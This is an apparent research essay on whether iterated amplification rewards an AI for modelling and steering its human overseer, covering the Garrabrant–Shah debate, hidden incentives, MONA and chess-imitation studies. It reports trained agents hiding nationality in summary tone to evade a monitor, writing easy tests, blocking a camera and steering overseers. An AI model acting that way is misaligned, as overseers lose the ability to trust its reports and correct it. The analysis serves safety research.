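Garrabrant's worry about many iterations is partly right, because H can become more predictable over time even if training never rewards X for making H predictable. Suppose H asks three copies of X the bridge question itself and gives the majority answer. If each copy says yes with probability p, the majority says yes with probability 3p² − 2p³. X then learns to match the majority, so the next round starts with this new probability.

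Starting from 60%, the probability of yes rises to 65%, 72%, 80%, 90% and 97% over five rounds, and the uncertainty in H's answer falls from 0.67 nats to about 0.13. At each step X only matched H's latest answers, and the way H used X's help then moved the probability further. The result looks much as if X had been steering H, but the same process would have moved the probability towards no if X had started at 40%.

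H's own judgement limits this drift. If H followed the majority only half the time and otherwise gave an independent answer that was yes 60% of the time, the probability would settle at about 68%. Treutlein and Hudson say that the fixed point a forecaster reaches depends on where it starts and on the details of the procedure. They consider such a forecaster safer than one that picks the fixed point to suit its own score, although a fixed point reached by accident could also be bad.

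### From H to H' to X

The incentive to predict H is most obvious in H', whose whole task is to predict H's decisions. Early on, H' has to predict how H reacts to X's random answers. As X improves, H' has to predict how H reacts to answers that are plausible but slightly wrong, and those reactions may depend much more on what sort of person H is.

In this training, X learns about H only through H'. The data-processing inequality, a basic result of information theory, states that processing data cannot add information about where the data came from. If Z again stands for H's features, and they reach X only through targets that H' helped to write, then

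I(Z; X) ≤ I(Z; H').

Here X and H' stand for what each network has learned, and H' includes every earlier version that produced targets. Suppose H forgets to carry on 4% of sums, but H' has learned to make this mistake on only 1%. X then does best by predicting the mistake on 1% of sums. If the software always took the most probable answer from H' instead of sampling, the mistake would disappear from X's targets, and a question that H' answers "yes" 60% of the time would always be answered "yes". X also has an incentive to learn errors that H' makes and H doesn't, and it would learn nothing about people from them.

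The inequality limits only what X learns from this training. In the 2018 experiments, X started from random parameters, but a developer today would probably start from a language model that has already learned a lot about people from text. Amplification could then reward X for using that knowledge, even if H' supplied little of it.

H' also influences its own targets, though less directly. It shapes what X learns, X's subanswers reach H, and H's reactions become new data for H'. Since H' trains on recorded transcripts, training doesn't reward it for this influence either. If a designer passed gradients from X's loss back through H', training would reward X for subanswers that made H' predictable. Some of these might exploit quirks of the network and have no effect on a person, but others might also make H more predictable, since H' learned its reactions from H.

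### Choosing between training runs

A stop-gradient removes the reward for steering from each training step, but developers can reintroduce it when they choose between models. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies learners that can change the distribution of their own inputs. It defines an incentive as present if a behaviour would improve performance, and as hidden if the learner wouldn't pick up the behaviour even with unlimited capacity and training. By this broader definition, an incentive to steer H is present in iterated amplification, and the stop-gradient hides it.

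They built two small tests. In one, a learner predicts two random numbers that average zero, so the best guess for each is zero. But a guess above 0.5 for one number removes all the randomness from the other at the next step. Such a guess adds at least 0.25 to the expected squared error now and reduces the error later. Learners trained with ordinary gradient descent almost never guessed above 0.5. They then added population-based training, which runs several learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. With large populations, the learners often guessed above 0.5.

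In the other test, a learner plays a game against its own previous move. Defecting gains half a point now but loses a full point at the next step, so a learner trained only on the current reward should defect. Population-based training often produced learners that cooperated, even when selection happened after every step. Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action from experience, cooperated 80–90% of the time in three of five runs without any selection. A learner that usually repeats its moves tends to cooperate right after cooperating, so Q-learning attributed the reward from the previous move to the current one.

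Selecting among trained models could also favor a version of X that leads H. Suppose a developer trains twenty versions of X, each with its own H, and keeps the one with the lowest loss. A version that happens to give leading subanswers has a loss of 0.20 on the bridge question, against 0.67 for one that gives plain subanswers. The developer would keep the leading version, although gradient descent never rewarded it for leading H. The same applies to a search over learning rates or other settings, which Treutlein and Hudson mention as a hidden way to get around stop-gradients.

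Krueger and colleagues tried to prevent this by rotating the learners through several copies of the environment, so that whatever a learner did to its surroundings benefited the next one. This brought the unwanted behaviour close to its level under ordinary training, though with ten learners and selection at every step, the learners still cooperated up to 20% of the time. Rotation didn't work well in a simulated news recommender, where population-based training made the predictions more accurate but also changed the users more. The extra change appeared only in learners with accuracy above 60%. A developer of X could instead compare all the versions on one set of answers that none of them had helped to produce, so that no version would gain from having made its own H predictable.

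### Rewarding answers instead of imitating them

Garrabrant's argument applies to the supervised version of iterated amplification. Christiano and colleagues suspect that many important applications would instead learn a reward function from Amplify^H(X) and train X to maximise it. H would judge answers with X's help, and X would learn to give the answers that score highest.

Training the model on H's scores, instead of training it to imitate H's answers, removes much of the protection. Suppose H, helped by X, would write a cautious answer 90% of the time and an overconfident one 10% of the time. A model that imitates H learns these proportions. But if H scores finished answers, giving the cautious one 0.7 on average and the overconfident one 0.8, a model that maximises the score should give the overconfident answer every time. H reads the answer before scoring it, so anything in the answer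 that sways H can earn a reward. A stop-gradient through the copies of X that help H doesn't change this.

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) gives a rule based on causal influence diagrams, which use arrows to show what can affect what. An agent can gain reward by influencing something only if that thing lies on a path of arrows from one of the agent's decisions to its reward. When X imitates, no arrow runs from its answer to H's answer to the same question. Arrows do run from X's subanswer to H's final answer and on to X's loss on the main question, but the stop-gradient leaves that loss out of the score for the subanswer. When X maximises H's rating, a path runs from X's answer through H's judgement to the reward. The diagrams can show that an incentive is absent, but not that one exists, because an arrow shows only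 a possible influence and H might be impossible to sway.

A designer can still limit how far ahead the rewards reach. In *MONA*, a Google DeepMind paper with Shah as senior author, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) trained agents only on the immediate reward for each action plus an overseer's approval, which reflects how useful the overseer expects the action to be. Ordinary reinforcement learning (RL) would also credit the action with the rewards that follow. The paper proves that a MONA agent has no incentive to control later states or rewards, but the agent does have an incentive to control the approval of its current action, for example by misleading the overseer.

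The researchers compared MONA with ordinary RL in three settings:

| Task | What ordinary RL learned | What MONA learned |
|---|---|---|
| Write tests for a program, then write the program | Easy tests that poor programs could pass | Better programs, as judged by separate tests |
| Summarise a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decide from the summary | To hide the nationality in the summary's tone | Decisions that didn't depend on nationality |
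| Push one block into a hole under a camera | To block the camera and push in a second block | To push in one block |

The loan task most resembles a subanswer that steers a later decision. By design, nationality always predicted the correct decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model trained with ordinary RL described the same finances more or less favourably depending on nationality, and its decision step learned to use the difference. The MONA model scored about as well as possible without knowing the nationality.

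The researchers then based the approval on a frozen copy of the decision-maker, which received each summary and made a decision. The better that decision turned out, the higher the approval. The model again learned to put nationality into the tone of its summaries, and the frozen copy's decisions followed that tone. The model no longer benefited from coordinating with its own future self, but it still benefited from steering the frozen copy. Iterated amplification would have the same problem if a designer scored each subanswer by how good H's final answer turned out to be. The protection would remain only if H approved each subanswer for how useful it seems, without seeing its effects.

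MONA has no effect on tricks that work within a single step, such as telling a rater what the rater already believes. For longer schemes, it removes only the reward, so a model might still carry one out for some other reason. It also reduces performance, because an overseer can't approve a move without seeing its merit. Farquhar and colleagues cite AlphaGo's 37th move in its second game against Lee Sedol, which looked like a blunder to top players and turned out to be brilliant. They don't recommend the method for present systems, where they think better monitoring is enough.

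## Which tasks and ways of working make the incentive weak or strong

Even when training doesn't reward X for steering H, X still lowers its loss by predicting H. How much it gains depends on how much of each answer comes from H rather than from the subject. In the February comments, Shah described this as a spectrum, with the 2018 puzzles at one end and sales and marketing at the other. Transistor design falls in between, because X would mainly learn about transistors.

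In the conversation that Bensinger published, Shah imagined a scale from 0 to 10 for how much a system models humans. He said a system's position on the scale depends mainly on what its developers want it to do, and much less on where its feedback comes from. Iterated amplification is a way of providing feedback, so he thought developers could use it to build a very capable physics system that knows little about people.

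Two examples support his view. Suppose a program counts clicks to train X to write advertisements. No person judges X's work, but X still has to learn what makes people click. In the permutation puzzle, X would gain nothing from knowing about humans, even if a person replaced the program and gave the same answers.

Garrabrant agreed that the task matters. He added that the result also depends on how developers set up the amplification, including the instructions they give to the people who answer. Shah accepted this.

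### Five tasks compared

The incentive to predict people in general is strong when the subject and the procedure leave much of the answer open, H's traits predict how H fills the gap, the same traits matter for many kinds of question, and such questions are common in training. These four conditions follow from the loss measure, which weights the reduction in loss on each type of question by how often that type comes up. The ratings below are rough judgements, since nobody has measured these tasks.

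| Task | How far subject and procedure fix the answer | How well H's traits predict the rest | Whether the same traits recur across questions | Share of questions that leave room for H | Incentive to predict people in general |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation powers | Fully | Nothing is left to predict | No | None | None |
| Long multiplication by written rules | Almost fully | Fairly well, if slips follow a pattern | Only within arithmetic | All, but slips are rare | Very weak |
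| Transistor design | Mostly | Partly | Some do, such as caution about untested ideas | A minority | Weak to moderate |
| Open-ended legal or ethical judgement | Partly | Well | Yes, such as views on fairness and blame | Most | Strong |
| Advertising copy | Hardly at all | Well | Yes, such as taste and sense of humour | Nearly all | Strong |

To multiply 47 by 38 using the written rules, H works out 47 × 8 = 376 and 47 × 30 = 1,410, then adds them to get 1,786. If H forgets to carry the 5 from 7 × 8 = 56, the first product becomes 326 and the final answer 1,736. X can lower its loss slightly by learning that H tends to make this mistake. But that knowledge is useless outside arithmetic, so X has little reason to build a general model of people.

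Any competent engineer would measure the same leakage current in a transistor, because physics determines it. But transistor design also involves judgments, such as whether a 5% gain in speed is worth a 10% rise in cost, or whether to trust a design that nobody has built. H's caution could affect both of those judgments, as well as answers about materials and suppliers. Transistor design could therefore sit fairly low or fairly high on Shah's scale, depending on how many of its questions are choices rather than measurements.

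Legal questions leave more room for H's judgment. A statute might exempt tenants from paying for "fair wear and tear" without defining it, so H has to decide whether a scuffed floor counts. Someone who sides with the owner here may also side with owners in disputes about fences or refunds, and X could use that one trait to predict all of these answers. The choice of H would also matter. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) points out that values can differ between groups of people, and that aligning AI with human values means resolving uncertainties about human rationality, emotion and bias.

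To write advertising copy, X has to learn what customers find funny or trustworthy, and it can also learn the taste of the copywriter who plays H. If click counts replaced the copywriter, only the incentive to learn about customers would remain, but that is probably the larger incentive for most products.

A technical task can also create some incentive to predict humans if X has to explain its work. A system that writes reports for managers needs some idea of what readers find confusing, unlike a system that only outputs transistor designs.

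### Why oversight adds information about people

Garrabrant replied to Shah that H also has to oversee how X and its copies reach their answers, and that this oversight brings information about people into training even when the task doesn't.

If the task is to design a transistor, results-based feedback could come from a simulator that measures leakage and switching speed. Process-level feedback would come from H, who reads the reasoning behind the design and judges whether each step is sound and relevant. Two engineers would read the same leakage off the simulator, but they might disagree about whether an argument is convincing. In the 2018 version, H's judgment of the process affects X's training through the final answers, which depend on which subanswers H trusts.

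Suppose H reviews arguments about transistors that are all equally sound. Half use familiar methods and half use unfamiliar ones, and H approves 90% of the first group and 50% of the second. A model that doesn't know H's preference can do no better than give every argument a 70% chance of approval, for an average loss of 0.61 nats. A model that has learned the preference has an average loss of 0.51 nats. The reduction of 0.10 nats comes entirely from knowledge of H, even though every argument is about transistors, and knowing that H prefers the familiar could also help the model predict H's views on other subjects.

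Shah restated Garrabrant's point more generally. If people knew a correct standard for judging reasoning that didn't depend on humans, H could apply it, and the feedback would contain no information about H. But if no such standard exists, process-level feedback will necessarily contain information about people, and the system will learn it. Garrabrant said this was stronger than his own claim and tentatively endorsed it. Mathematics probably comes closest to having such a standard, because a program can check a formal proof line by line. But the check doesn't show whether an unfinished proof is making useful progress, so H would have to judge that from experience.

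Shah then conceded that for a task like doing good physics, process-level feedback might multiply the human information in training by ten, a number he said he had made up. For sales or marketing, he thought it would make almost no difference, perhaps adding 1%. At the end of the conversation, he said he hadn't appreciated this point at the start and had been making a stronger claim.

The two figures could describe the same amount of oversight. Let b be the amount of human information in a physics task with results-based feedback, and m the amount in a marketing task with the same feedback. Process-level feedback adds 9b to the first and 0.01m to the second, and these are equal if m is 900 times b. So H might reveal just as much by overseeing marketing as by overseeing physics, but the proportional increase would be much smaller because marketing already contains so much human information.

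Shah's claim about the task also holds despite his concession if the gap between tasks is large enough. When m is 900b, physics with process-level feedback has 10b of human information and marketing with results-based feedback has 900b, so the task still matters far more than the type of feedback. But if marketing initially had only five times as much human information as physics, process-level feedback on physics would be enough to give physics more than marketing.

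Garrabrant accepted that, for marketing tasks, process-level feedback adds little information about people. He still felt that it brought the system somewhat closer to manipulation, perhaps because information about how an overseer judges reasoning is more useful for misleading that overseer than information about customers.

### Strict instructions

The simplest way to keep H's traits out of the answers is to tell H exactly what to do. Garrabrant said he has hope only for a version of iterated amplification in which people follow sufficiently strict procedures.

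In the extreme case, H is a program. Iterated amplification can still be useful, because a designer may know a procedure that works but takes far too long to run. Christiano and colleagues note that for all five of their 2018 puzzle tasks, running the splitting rules directly, with each subquestion split again and again, would have been inefficient. Training gave X a fast way to get the same answers.

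Somebody has to write the procedure, though, and for hard problems nobody knows how. Garrabrant described iterated amplification as a way to get people's knowledge of how to break down and solve problems into an AI system. Strict rules exclude whatever part of that knowledge people can't put into words. Shah thought that the more good decision-making developers specify in advance, the faster the system learns, and that iterated amplification is the extreme case, in which people supply a great deal. Garrabrant was less sure that designers have much to learn from how people actually decide. He thought people's ideas about how decisions *should* be made might be just as useful.

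People also have to follow the instructions. In the discussion after the conversation, participant Joe Collman imagined asking someone "Do you like bananas?" while they sit beside a system that could tell them how to save lives. A person who cares about the world might ignore the question and pass on the more valuable information. Garrabrant replied that training could be made robust to people who occasionally ignore instructions. But if people reliably ignore them on some type of question, X will learn to do the same.

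The incentive to predict H, measured by how much this would reduce X's loss, depends on why H breaks the rules. If H breaks them at random on 1% of questions, X can't predict when, so knowing more about H barely helps. If H breaks them whenever the stakes seem high, X can reduce its loss by learning what H considers important. That knowledge would help on questions about any subject, so disobedience on principle creates a much stronger incentive to predict people in general than carelessness does.

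Designers could also have several people answer each question and use the majority answer. If three people each independently make the same multiplication slip 1% of the time, at least two of them make it on only 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³, or about 0.03%, of questions. Voting therefore removes most slips, though it triples the work. However, it gives shared opinions more influence on X's training data than they would have with one person. If each of the three would say yes to an ethical question with probability 70%, the majority says yes 78% of the time.

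### Small questions without context

Christiano describes a similar limit to voting in *universality and security amplification*. He imagines that on one day in a million he has an urge to watch the world burn. A large group of his copies could outvote the one with the urge. But a clever argument might persuade him to sabotage the whole collaboration, and ten copies who read the same argument would all be persuaded. He calls such a situation an "attack" and proposes to defend against it by limiting what each copy can see.

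William Saunders, an alignment researcher, contrasted two versions of iterated amplification on this basis. In "high-bandwidth" oversight, a person spends fifteen minutes to a day on each question, reads as much of the material as they can, and answers in ordinary language. In "low-bandwidth" oversight, the person sees only items from a limited set of possible inputs. Subanswers must also come from this set, but the person can pass longer pieces of information to other copies without looking at them.

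Saunders reports Christiano's guess that a set of 10⁸ possible inputs would probably be safe and a set of 10³⁰ probably wouldn't. The smaller set allows inputs of about ten words of typical English text, and the larger about 38. Designers could record what H does with each of the 10⁸ inputs and replace H with the resulting lookup table. At one minute per entry, a thousand people working 2,000 hours a year could fill in the table in about ten months.

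Christiano's aim in limiting the inputs was security, but the limit also affects how much X can learn about H. Someone who sees only "What is 7 × 8?" has little to react to, and designers could inspect the table and correct entries that reflect a bias. But if the table records H's gut reactions to 10⁸ phrases, X still has to reproduce them, and the shortest way to encode them might well be a general model of H. The incentive to predict H falls only if H fills in the table by explicit rules, or if someone edits out the entries that don't follow from such rules.

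Removing context can even increase the incentive. Suppose the question is "Is a two-week delay serious?" and half of all people are worriers. If H knows that the delay affects a routine inspection, worriers say no 88% of the time and everyone else 92%, so learning whether H is a worrier reduces the expected log loss by only about 0.002 nats. Without the context, H has to guess what the delay affects, and the figures might be 30% and 80%. The reduction is then about 0.13 nats, roughly sixty times as large. Designers would therefore have to make each small question unambiguous as well as short.

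The system could also lose much of its ability. Wei Dai, who had discussed the proposal with Christiano, pointed out that such a system wouldn't end up reasoning like a human. People use knowledge that they can't spell out and can apply only when they see the whole task. Someone who translates a text a few words at a time, for example, loses much of their skill as a translator. Christiano suggested that the system could learn to use outside resources safely, including human translators. This would recover the skill, but it would also bring back information about people through those resources.

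Christiano thought that small steps could add up to a task like recognising a picture. He played three rounds of a game in which two debaters argued about an image in front of a judge. A debater might say that the image shows a cat because it has pointed ears, then that two lines forming an ear meet at 60 degrees, and so on down to a single pixel, which the judge could look at. He concluded that an honest debater could win quite easily and that amplification could probably classify images in the same way. If so, X would learn an explicit procedure that reflects little of how people see, but it would need a very long chain of steps.

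Saunders concluded that in low-bandwidth oversight, people first work out how to reason explicitly and the AI then learns from that explicit reasoning. Before training begins, designers would need a way to split tasks that is both capable and corrigible (roughly, the system helps its users and accepts correction). He gave an example of a split that isn't corrigible. If H divides "What action does the user want me to take?" into "What are the user's values?" and "What action is best according to these values?", the system will optimise for its own approximation of those values, which may be wrong. Saunders became more nervous about whether the approach would work when he realised that Christiano probably intended the low-bandwidth version.

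There is also a case for deliberately giving H some context. During the discussion, Rob Miles asked whether people in HCH, the idealised team of copies, must be unaware of their place in it. Garrabrant said that one would want to tell them, by attaching a budget to each question. Someone with a budget of 10¹⁰⁰ might pass half of it to a copy, who might pass on half of that, until after 333 halvings the budget falls below 1 and the last copy has to answer alone. Garrabrant said that without such a budget, HCH might have more than one fixed point. Miles added that a budget suited to a question's difficulty might reassure people that the question is worth answering. But H can also infer from the budget how important a question is, and H's priorities can then affect the answer.

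### The mix of questions

Designers could try to leave out of training the questions that reveal most about H. Suppose 98% of the questions in a transistor project are technical, and learning about H saves 0.001 nats on each. The remaining 2% are about priorities, such as how to weigh speed against cost, and learning about H saves 0.2 nats on each. The average saving is 0.98 × 0.001 + 0.02 × 0.2, or about 0.005 nats. About four fifths of that comes from the questions about priorities, so leaving them out would remove most of the incentive to learn about H.

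But the method limits which questions designers can leave out, because X has to learn to answer every subquestion that H will ask. In the permutation task, for example, the answers for all higher powers depend on squares and cubes. If Christiano and colleagues had picked powers from 2 to 63 evenly, only 3% of the questions would have been about squares and cubes, and about half would have been about powers of 32 or more. They instead gave each doubling range (2 to 3, 4 to 7, and so on) an equal chance, which raised the share of squares and cubes to 20%.

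Questions about priorities could be in the same position. If most decisions in the transistor project eventually depend on how to weigh speed against cost, training has to include that question often enough for X to get it right. If designers leave it out of training, H will still ask it, and X will answer from what it has learned elsewhere.

A better option may be to treat priorities as primitive questions, which H looks up in a specification instead of asking X. The designers would write the specification, setting limits such as a maximum cost and a maximum leakage. This moves the value judgement out of training and into a document that people can read. It works only for priorities that somebody can state in advance, and a mistake in the specification would affect every design. Answering legal or ethical questions mostly involves weighing considerations against each other, so a specification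 for them would have to contain nearly everything that X was supposed to learn.

### Feedback on results alone

Shah noted that developers can run iterated amplification without process-level feedback. They can tell people to write only the results, or replace the people with a program that scores results. He agreed that this defeats the method's purpose. The same is true of debate, a related method in which two AI systems argue in front of a human judge. Shah said that debate without any judgement of the arguments would be like AlphaZero, which learned chess and Go by playing against itself.

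When a person writes only results, their opinions can still affect those results, especially where there is no right answer. An automatic score removes H entirely, but designers can use one only where it exists. Christiano and colleagues point out that if they had an outside measure of quality, they wouldn't need a person to split up the question and could let an AI search for whatever predictor worked best. In their transit example, each new result would take about ten years to arrive. Designers who can't wait that long may choose a faster proxy, such as reported passenger satisfaction, which gives X an incentive to learn about passengers.

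Results-based feedback also leaves the reasoning unsupervised. Garrabrant compared it to running a form of evolution, in which the system has to discover how to reason and might do so in an alien way that people find hard to understand. Shah said the system's process "could be wild". Garrabrant thought this danger was different in kind from the danger of human modelling, and he wasn't sure which was worse. A designer who drops process-level feedback to keep X from learning about people therefore loses one of the main ways to check that X reasons as intended.

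### Replacing the humans with aliens

Garrabrant suspected that neither he nor Shah had described the best form of iterated amplification. He said the version Christiano had in mind might not depend on whether the helpers are humans or other capable beings. As a test, he later proposed that iterated amplification, if it works as it should, ought to work as well or almost as well when well-intentioned aliens replace all the humans.

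Hobson objected that the aliens wouldn't understand English, and that the system gets its English from the people in it. Garrabrant replied that he had in mind tasks like physics problems, where the helpers only have to solve the problem safely. For a social problem, the system would need to know how people behave, but he thought that knowledge should come from a separate source. Humans could answer factual questions about society, while the aliens did all the splitting and combining. He added that he might be wrong.

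Computing permutation powers passes this test easily, and so does long multiplication, although the aliens might make different mistakes from humans. Aliens could also design a good transistor from a specification. They would do badly at legal and ethical questions unless humans supplied the values at every step, and they could write advertisements only after asking a lot of questions about customers.

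Values can matter even in simple tasks. Hobson gave the example of asking a system to put two strawberries on a plate. People would do this without destroying the world because they share unstated assumptions, and he thought the humans were in the system to supply them. Garrabrant partly agreed. He thought the basics of human values come from the individual helpers, but that the rest should come from the system's users. Well-intentioned aliens in the helpers' place would therefore need to know at least what humans regard as harm.

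If a task passes the test, it doesn't need human traits, but training may still reward X for learning them. For example, humans and aliens might design equally good transistors that differ in many small ways, and a model trained on the human designs would lower its loss by learning the human preferences behind them. Because the task passes the test, designers could remove those preferences, for instance with a fuller specification, without making the transistors worse.

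### A skill that is not specific to humans

Garrabrant was unsure whether people have a "core" of decision-making that they can use but can't write down as code. If they do, developers would have a good reason to use iterated amplification, since only people could supply that skill, and Garrabrant thought developers could then use the method fairly safely.

He then considered a narrower version, in which people have a core for solving differential equations. A mathematician may sense which substitution will simplify an equation without being able to explain why, and the substitution works for anyone who tries it. If H contributed only this sense, H's answers would contain hardly any human-specific information. But Garrabrant thought that in iterated amplification H would also have to oversee the process. The mathematician has to decide whether to trust a subanswer and when to give up on an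 approach, and a talent for substitutions isn't enough to make those decisions.

Shah wondered whether he believed that people have such a core, but didn't answer. Elsewhere in the conversation he listed some beliefs that incline him against the idea, while warning that he was stating them more confidently than he held them. Two were that good reasoning is necessarily messy and that no sharp line separates it from what humans want. If both are true, X can't learn to reason from people without also learning a good deal about them.

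Even if a core exists, it would be hard to tell whether X had learned it. The loss measure counts what X gains beyond the subject and the procedure, so one would have to count the core as part of the procedure, but nobody can write it down. Comparing different people doesn't solve this, because they might all choose the same approach either because it is the best one or because all humans share a bias. Garrabrant's aliens could help, since an approach that humans and aliens both arrive at is less likely to be a human quirk. The nearest practical substitute would be an AI system that learned the subject without any human answers, and such a system exists only where results are easy to check.

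### Side channels

Hobson doubted that even strict procedures would keep information about people out of their answers. If people are only solving equations, he said, there will still be "side channels", ways for information to get into an answer apart from its intended content. For example, H might list an equation's solutions in a particular order, or prefer ½ to 0.5. Both forms are correct, so an instruction to solve the equation doesn't determine which one H writes.

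This could easily happen in the shortest-path task, one of the 2018 puzzles, where H sometimes has to choose at random between asking X for another suggestion and picking a random neighbouring point. The program that played H could choose at random, but people are bad at it. Suppose two neighbouring points are equally good first steps, and H always takes the one listed first instead of picking evenly. A model that learns this habit lowers its loss by ln 2, or about 0.69 nats, on each such question. That is over four times the reduction from learning the dropped carries in the addition example, even though H never gives a wrong answer.

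Designers can close the side channels they know about by requiring a standard form for every answer and letting software make the random choices. This protects X better than it protects H', which can still learn habits from H's subquestions. But most of these habits are narrow. Knowing that H prefers ½ to 0.5 doesn't help a model predict what H thinks about a tenant's scuffed floor, so a side channel of this kind adds little to the incentive to predict people in general.

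Garrabrant granted that side channels exist in theory and would be a concern in the limit of very capable systems. He thought it might be possible to have the system monitor itself so that they didn't interfere, and to produce something very useful before they became a problem. Hobson replied "Fair enough", and neither estimated how much information such channels would carry.

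## What experiments show models learn about the people who answer

No published experiment appears to have measured how much X gains from predicting H inside iterated amplification. Christiano and colleagues used a program as H and left using people to future work. In *Iterated Decomposition* (2023), programmers split questions about scientific papers into steps for a language model, inspected the results with a debugger and revised the steps. The paper leaves distillation (training a model on the results) to later work, so no model in it could gain from predicting the programmers.

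The nearest evidence comes from models that researchers trained on human decisions for other reasons, mostly in chess, text labelling and psychology experiments.

### Predicting chess moves

Chess suits this question because an engine, a program that plays far better than any person, can account for nearly everything in an answer that comes from the game rather than the player. If a network predicts people's moves better than an engine does, it has probably learned something about people.

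McIlroy-Young, Sen and colleagues (2020), in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, trained nine networks called Maia to predict the move a person played in a given chess position. Each network learned from 12 million games on Lichess, a free chess site, between players in one band of ratings. The bands ran from 1100 to 1900, and the average Lichess rating, a measure of playing strength, was 1525. The researchers tested each network on about 500,000 positions from each band. They left out the first moves of each game, which players often know by heart, and moves made with under 30 seconds left.

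Stockfish, a chess engine that searches possible continuations, chose the same move as the human player 33–41% of the time. Leela, a neural-network engine that learned by playing itself, matched the player at most 46% of the time. The Maia networks ranged from 46% to almost 53%, and each did best on players rated close to those it had trained on. They also predicted serious mistakes better than Leela did.

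Weakening a chess engine didn't make it play more like a human. The deepest-searching version of Stockfish was among the best at predicting the moves of players of almost every strength, including weak ones. When Maia searched ahead before answering, its accuracy at predicting human moves dropped by 5 to 10 percentage points, so better chess did not always bring better predictions of people.

Maia's lead over Leela is only an indirect measure of the incentive. Leela picks the move it rates highest, and nobody had fitted it to give probabilities for human moves. A fairer baseline would be a network that receives an engine's score for every legal move and learns how often people choose moves with each score. It would capture people's general preference for good moves, but not which good moves they overlook. Its accuracy would probably fall between Leela's and Maia's, in which case the lead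 overstates how much learning particular human habits improves accuracy.

Comparing Maia's accuracy with and without earlier moves is a cleaner test. The best move in chess depends only on the current position and a few extra facts, such as whether castling is still allowed. But giving Maia the previous 12 positions raised its accuracy by 3 percentage points. Earlier moves can reveal a plan the player is still following, or a kind of threat the player tends to miss. Some of the gain might instead come from the network's limited size, because the latest moves could help it find the part of the board that matters.

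### From skill levels to single players

Nine separate networks can't share what they learn. *Maia-2* (Tang, Jiao et al., 2024) replaced them with a single network that receives both players' ratings along with the position. On the paper's test set, it matched 53.25% of moves on average, compared with 51.39% for the best of the older networks. Perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely moves that a prediction leaves open, fell from 4.67 to 4.07, which reduces log loss by ln(4.67/4.07), or about 0.14 nats per move. Part of this reduction must come from the new design and training data, so it doesn't measure the benefit of sharing alone.

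The single network's predictions were also more consistent across ratings. The probability it gave the correct move rose steadily with rating in 27% of a random sample of positions, compared with 1% for the separate networks. Those networks might predict that players at one level find a move, slightly better players miss it, and still better ones find it again.

Tang and colleagues dropped the earlier positions, which they thought had little effect, in exchange for faster training. Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Chessformer*, put them back. Accuracy rose substantially as they went from no earlier positions to seven, and 31 brought no significant further gain. Their network, Maia-3, is the most accurate of those they compared on 884,049 positions from fast games:

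| Model | Parameters | Sees earlier moves | Moves predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maia, using the network closest to the player's rating | 92 million | No | 51.6% |
| Maia-2 | 23 million | No | 52.0% |
| GPT-3.5, a general language model | 175 billion | Yes | 53.7% |
| Allie, a transformer trained on game records, with search | 355 million | Yes | 55.9% |
| Maia-3 | 79 million | Yes | 57.1% |

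Maia-2 trained on slower games, which may have put it at a disadvantage. No model could reach 100% accuracy, because the same player may choose differently in the same position on another day.

Predicting a particular person takes either much more data or a good model of other people. According to *Matilda* (2026), fine-tuning Maia on one player's games raised accuracy by 4 to 5 percentage points but needed at least 5,000 games. With about 1,000 games, fine-tuning didn't help and often made predictions worse. At 40 moves a game, 5,000 games contain 200,000 decisions, about eight times as many as the 24,000 calls to H in the most demanding of the 2018 puzzles.

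Maia4All, a later system from *Learning to Imitate with Less* (2025), needs far fewer games. It first learns detailed descriptions of a set of prototype players, then uses these as the starting point for a new player. According to *Matilda*, it needs only about 20 games, or 800 decisions by the same count. The 2025 paper reports a gain of 2.5 percentage points, compared with 0.5 for ordinary fine-tuning on few games. The human predictor H' would also have limited data, since H can answer only so many questions. If the chess results carry over, an H' that already had a good model of how people differ could learn H's habits from a modest number of transcripts.

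### Player skill inside a network

Maia-2 receives the players' ratings as an input. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, asked whether a network would learn to estimate players' skill without being given it. He trained small language models with no prior knowledge of chess to predict the next character in 16 million Lichess games, written as text that included the moves but no ratings.

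He then trained linear probes, simple classifiers that predict one property from a network's internal activity. One probe classified White's rating as below 1550 or above 2050, using positions between turns 25 and 35. It was right 90.5% of the time on the larger trained network and 69.3% of the time on a network of the same design with random parameters, so about 20 percentage points came from training. The task was fairly easy because it left out ratings from 1550 to 2050, the range that contains most players. When a probe predicted the exact rating instead, its average error was 150 points, compared with 215 for a network with random parameters.

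A probe can find information that a network never uses, so Karvonen also changed the network's activity. He calculated the average difference between strong players' games and weak players' games, and added or subtracted this "skill vector" while the network played. (A second version came from the probe itself.) The larger network's win rate against the weakest setting of Stockfish changed as follows:

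| Starting position | No change | Skill vector added | Skill vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| After 20 random moves | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |

The second row is more informative. Karvonen suggests one possible explanation, that after a string of random moves the network predicted the kind of moves weak players make. Adding the skill vector would then have reversed its low estimate of the players' skill. If so, the network was able to play better than it did, and it played badly because bad moves were the most likely continuation. Log loss alone led the network to learn a human trait that nobody had labelled. The trait was useful throughout a game, but the experiment only concerned chess.

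In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) studied what Maia-2 still encodes when it is given a low player rating. They collected over a million positions in which it predicts a blunder at the lowest rating and the best move at higher ones. They trained probes for 172 chess concepts, such as whether a particular piece is under threat. The probes were about 96% accurate on average, and their accuracy hardly changed with the rating. The network represented threats even when it predicted that a novice would ignore them.

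Next, they retrained only the output layer, which turns the model's internal activity into moves and holds 8.2% of the parameters. At the lowest ratings, the share of best moves rose from 14.4% to 82.8%. Some of this improvement may come from chess the new layers learned in retraining, since they were trained on correct moves. But training them only on activity from the highest rating still produced most of the improvement at lower ratings, which suggests that the activity at those ratings already contained much of the necessary information. The researchers chose positions that Maia-2 gets right at high ratings, so the figures don't describe its play in general.

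For the addition example, these results suggest that a network is more likely to work out 85 and separately store the fact that people write 75. There would have been less to recover from a network that had only copied the faulty procedure. But Maia-2 was also trained to predict good players, which strongly favors keeping the correct answer available. A network trained only on weak players might not keep it.

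### Outplaying the people in the data

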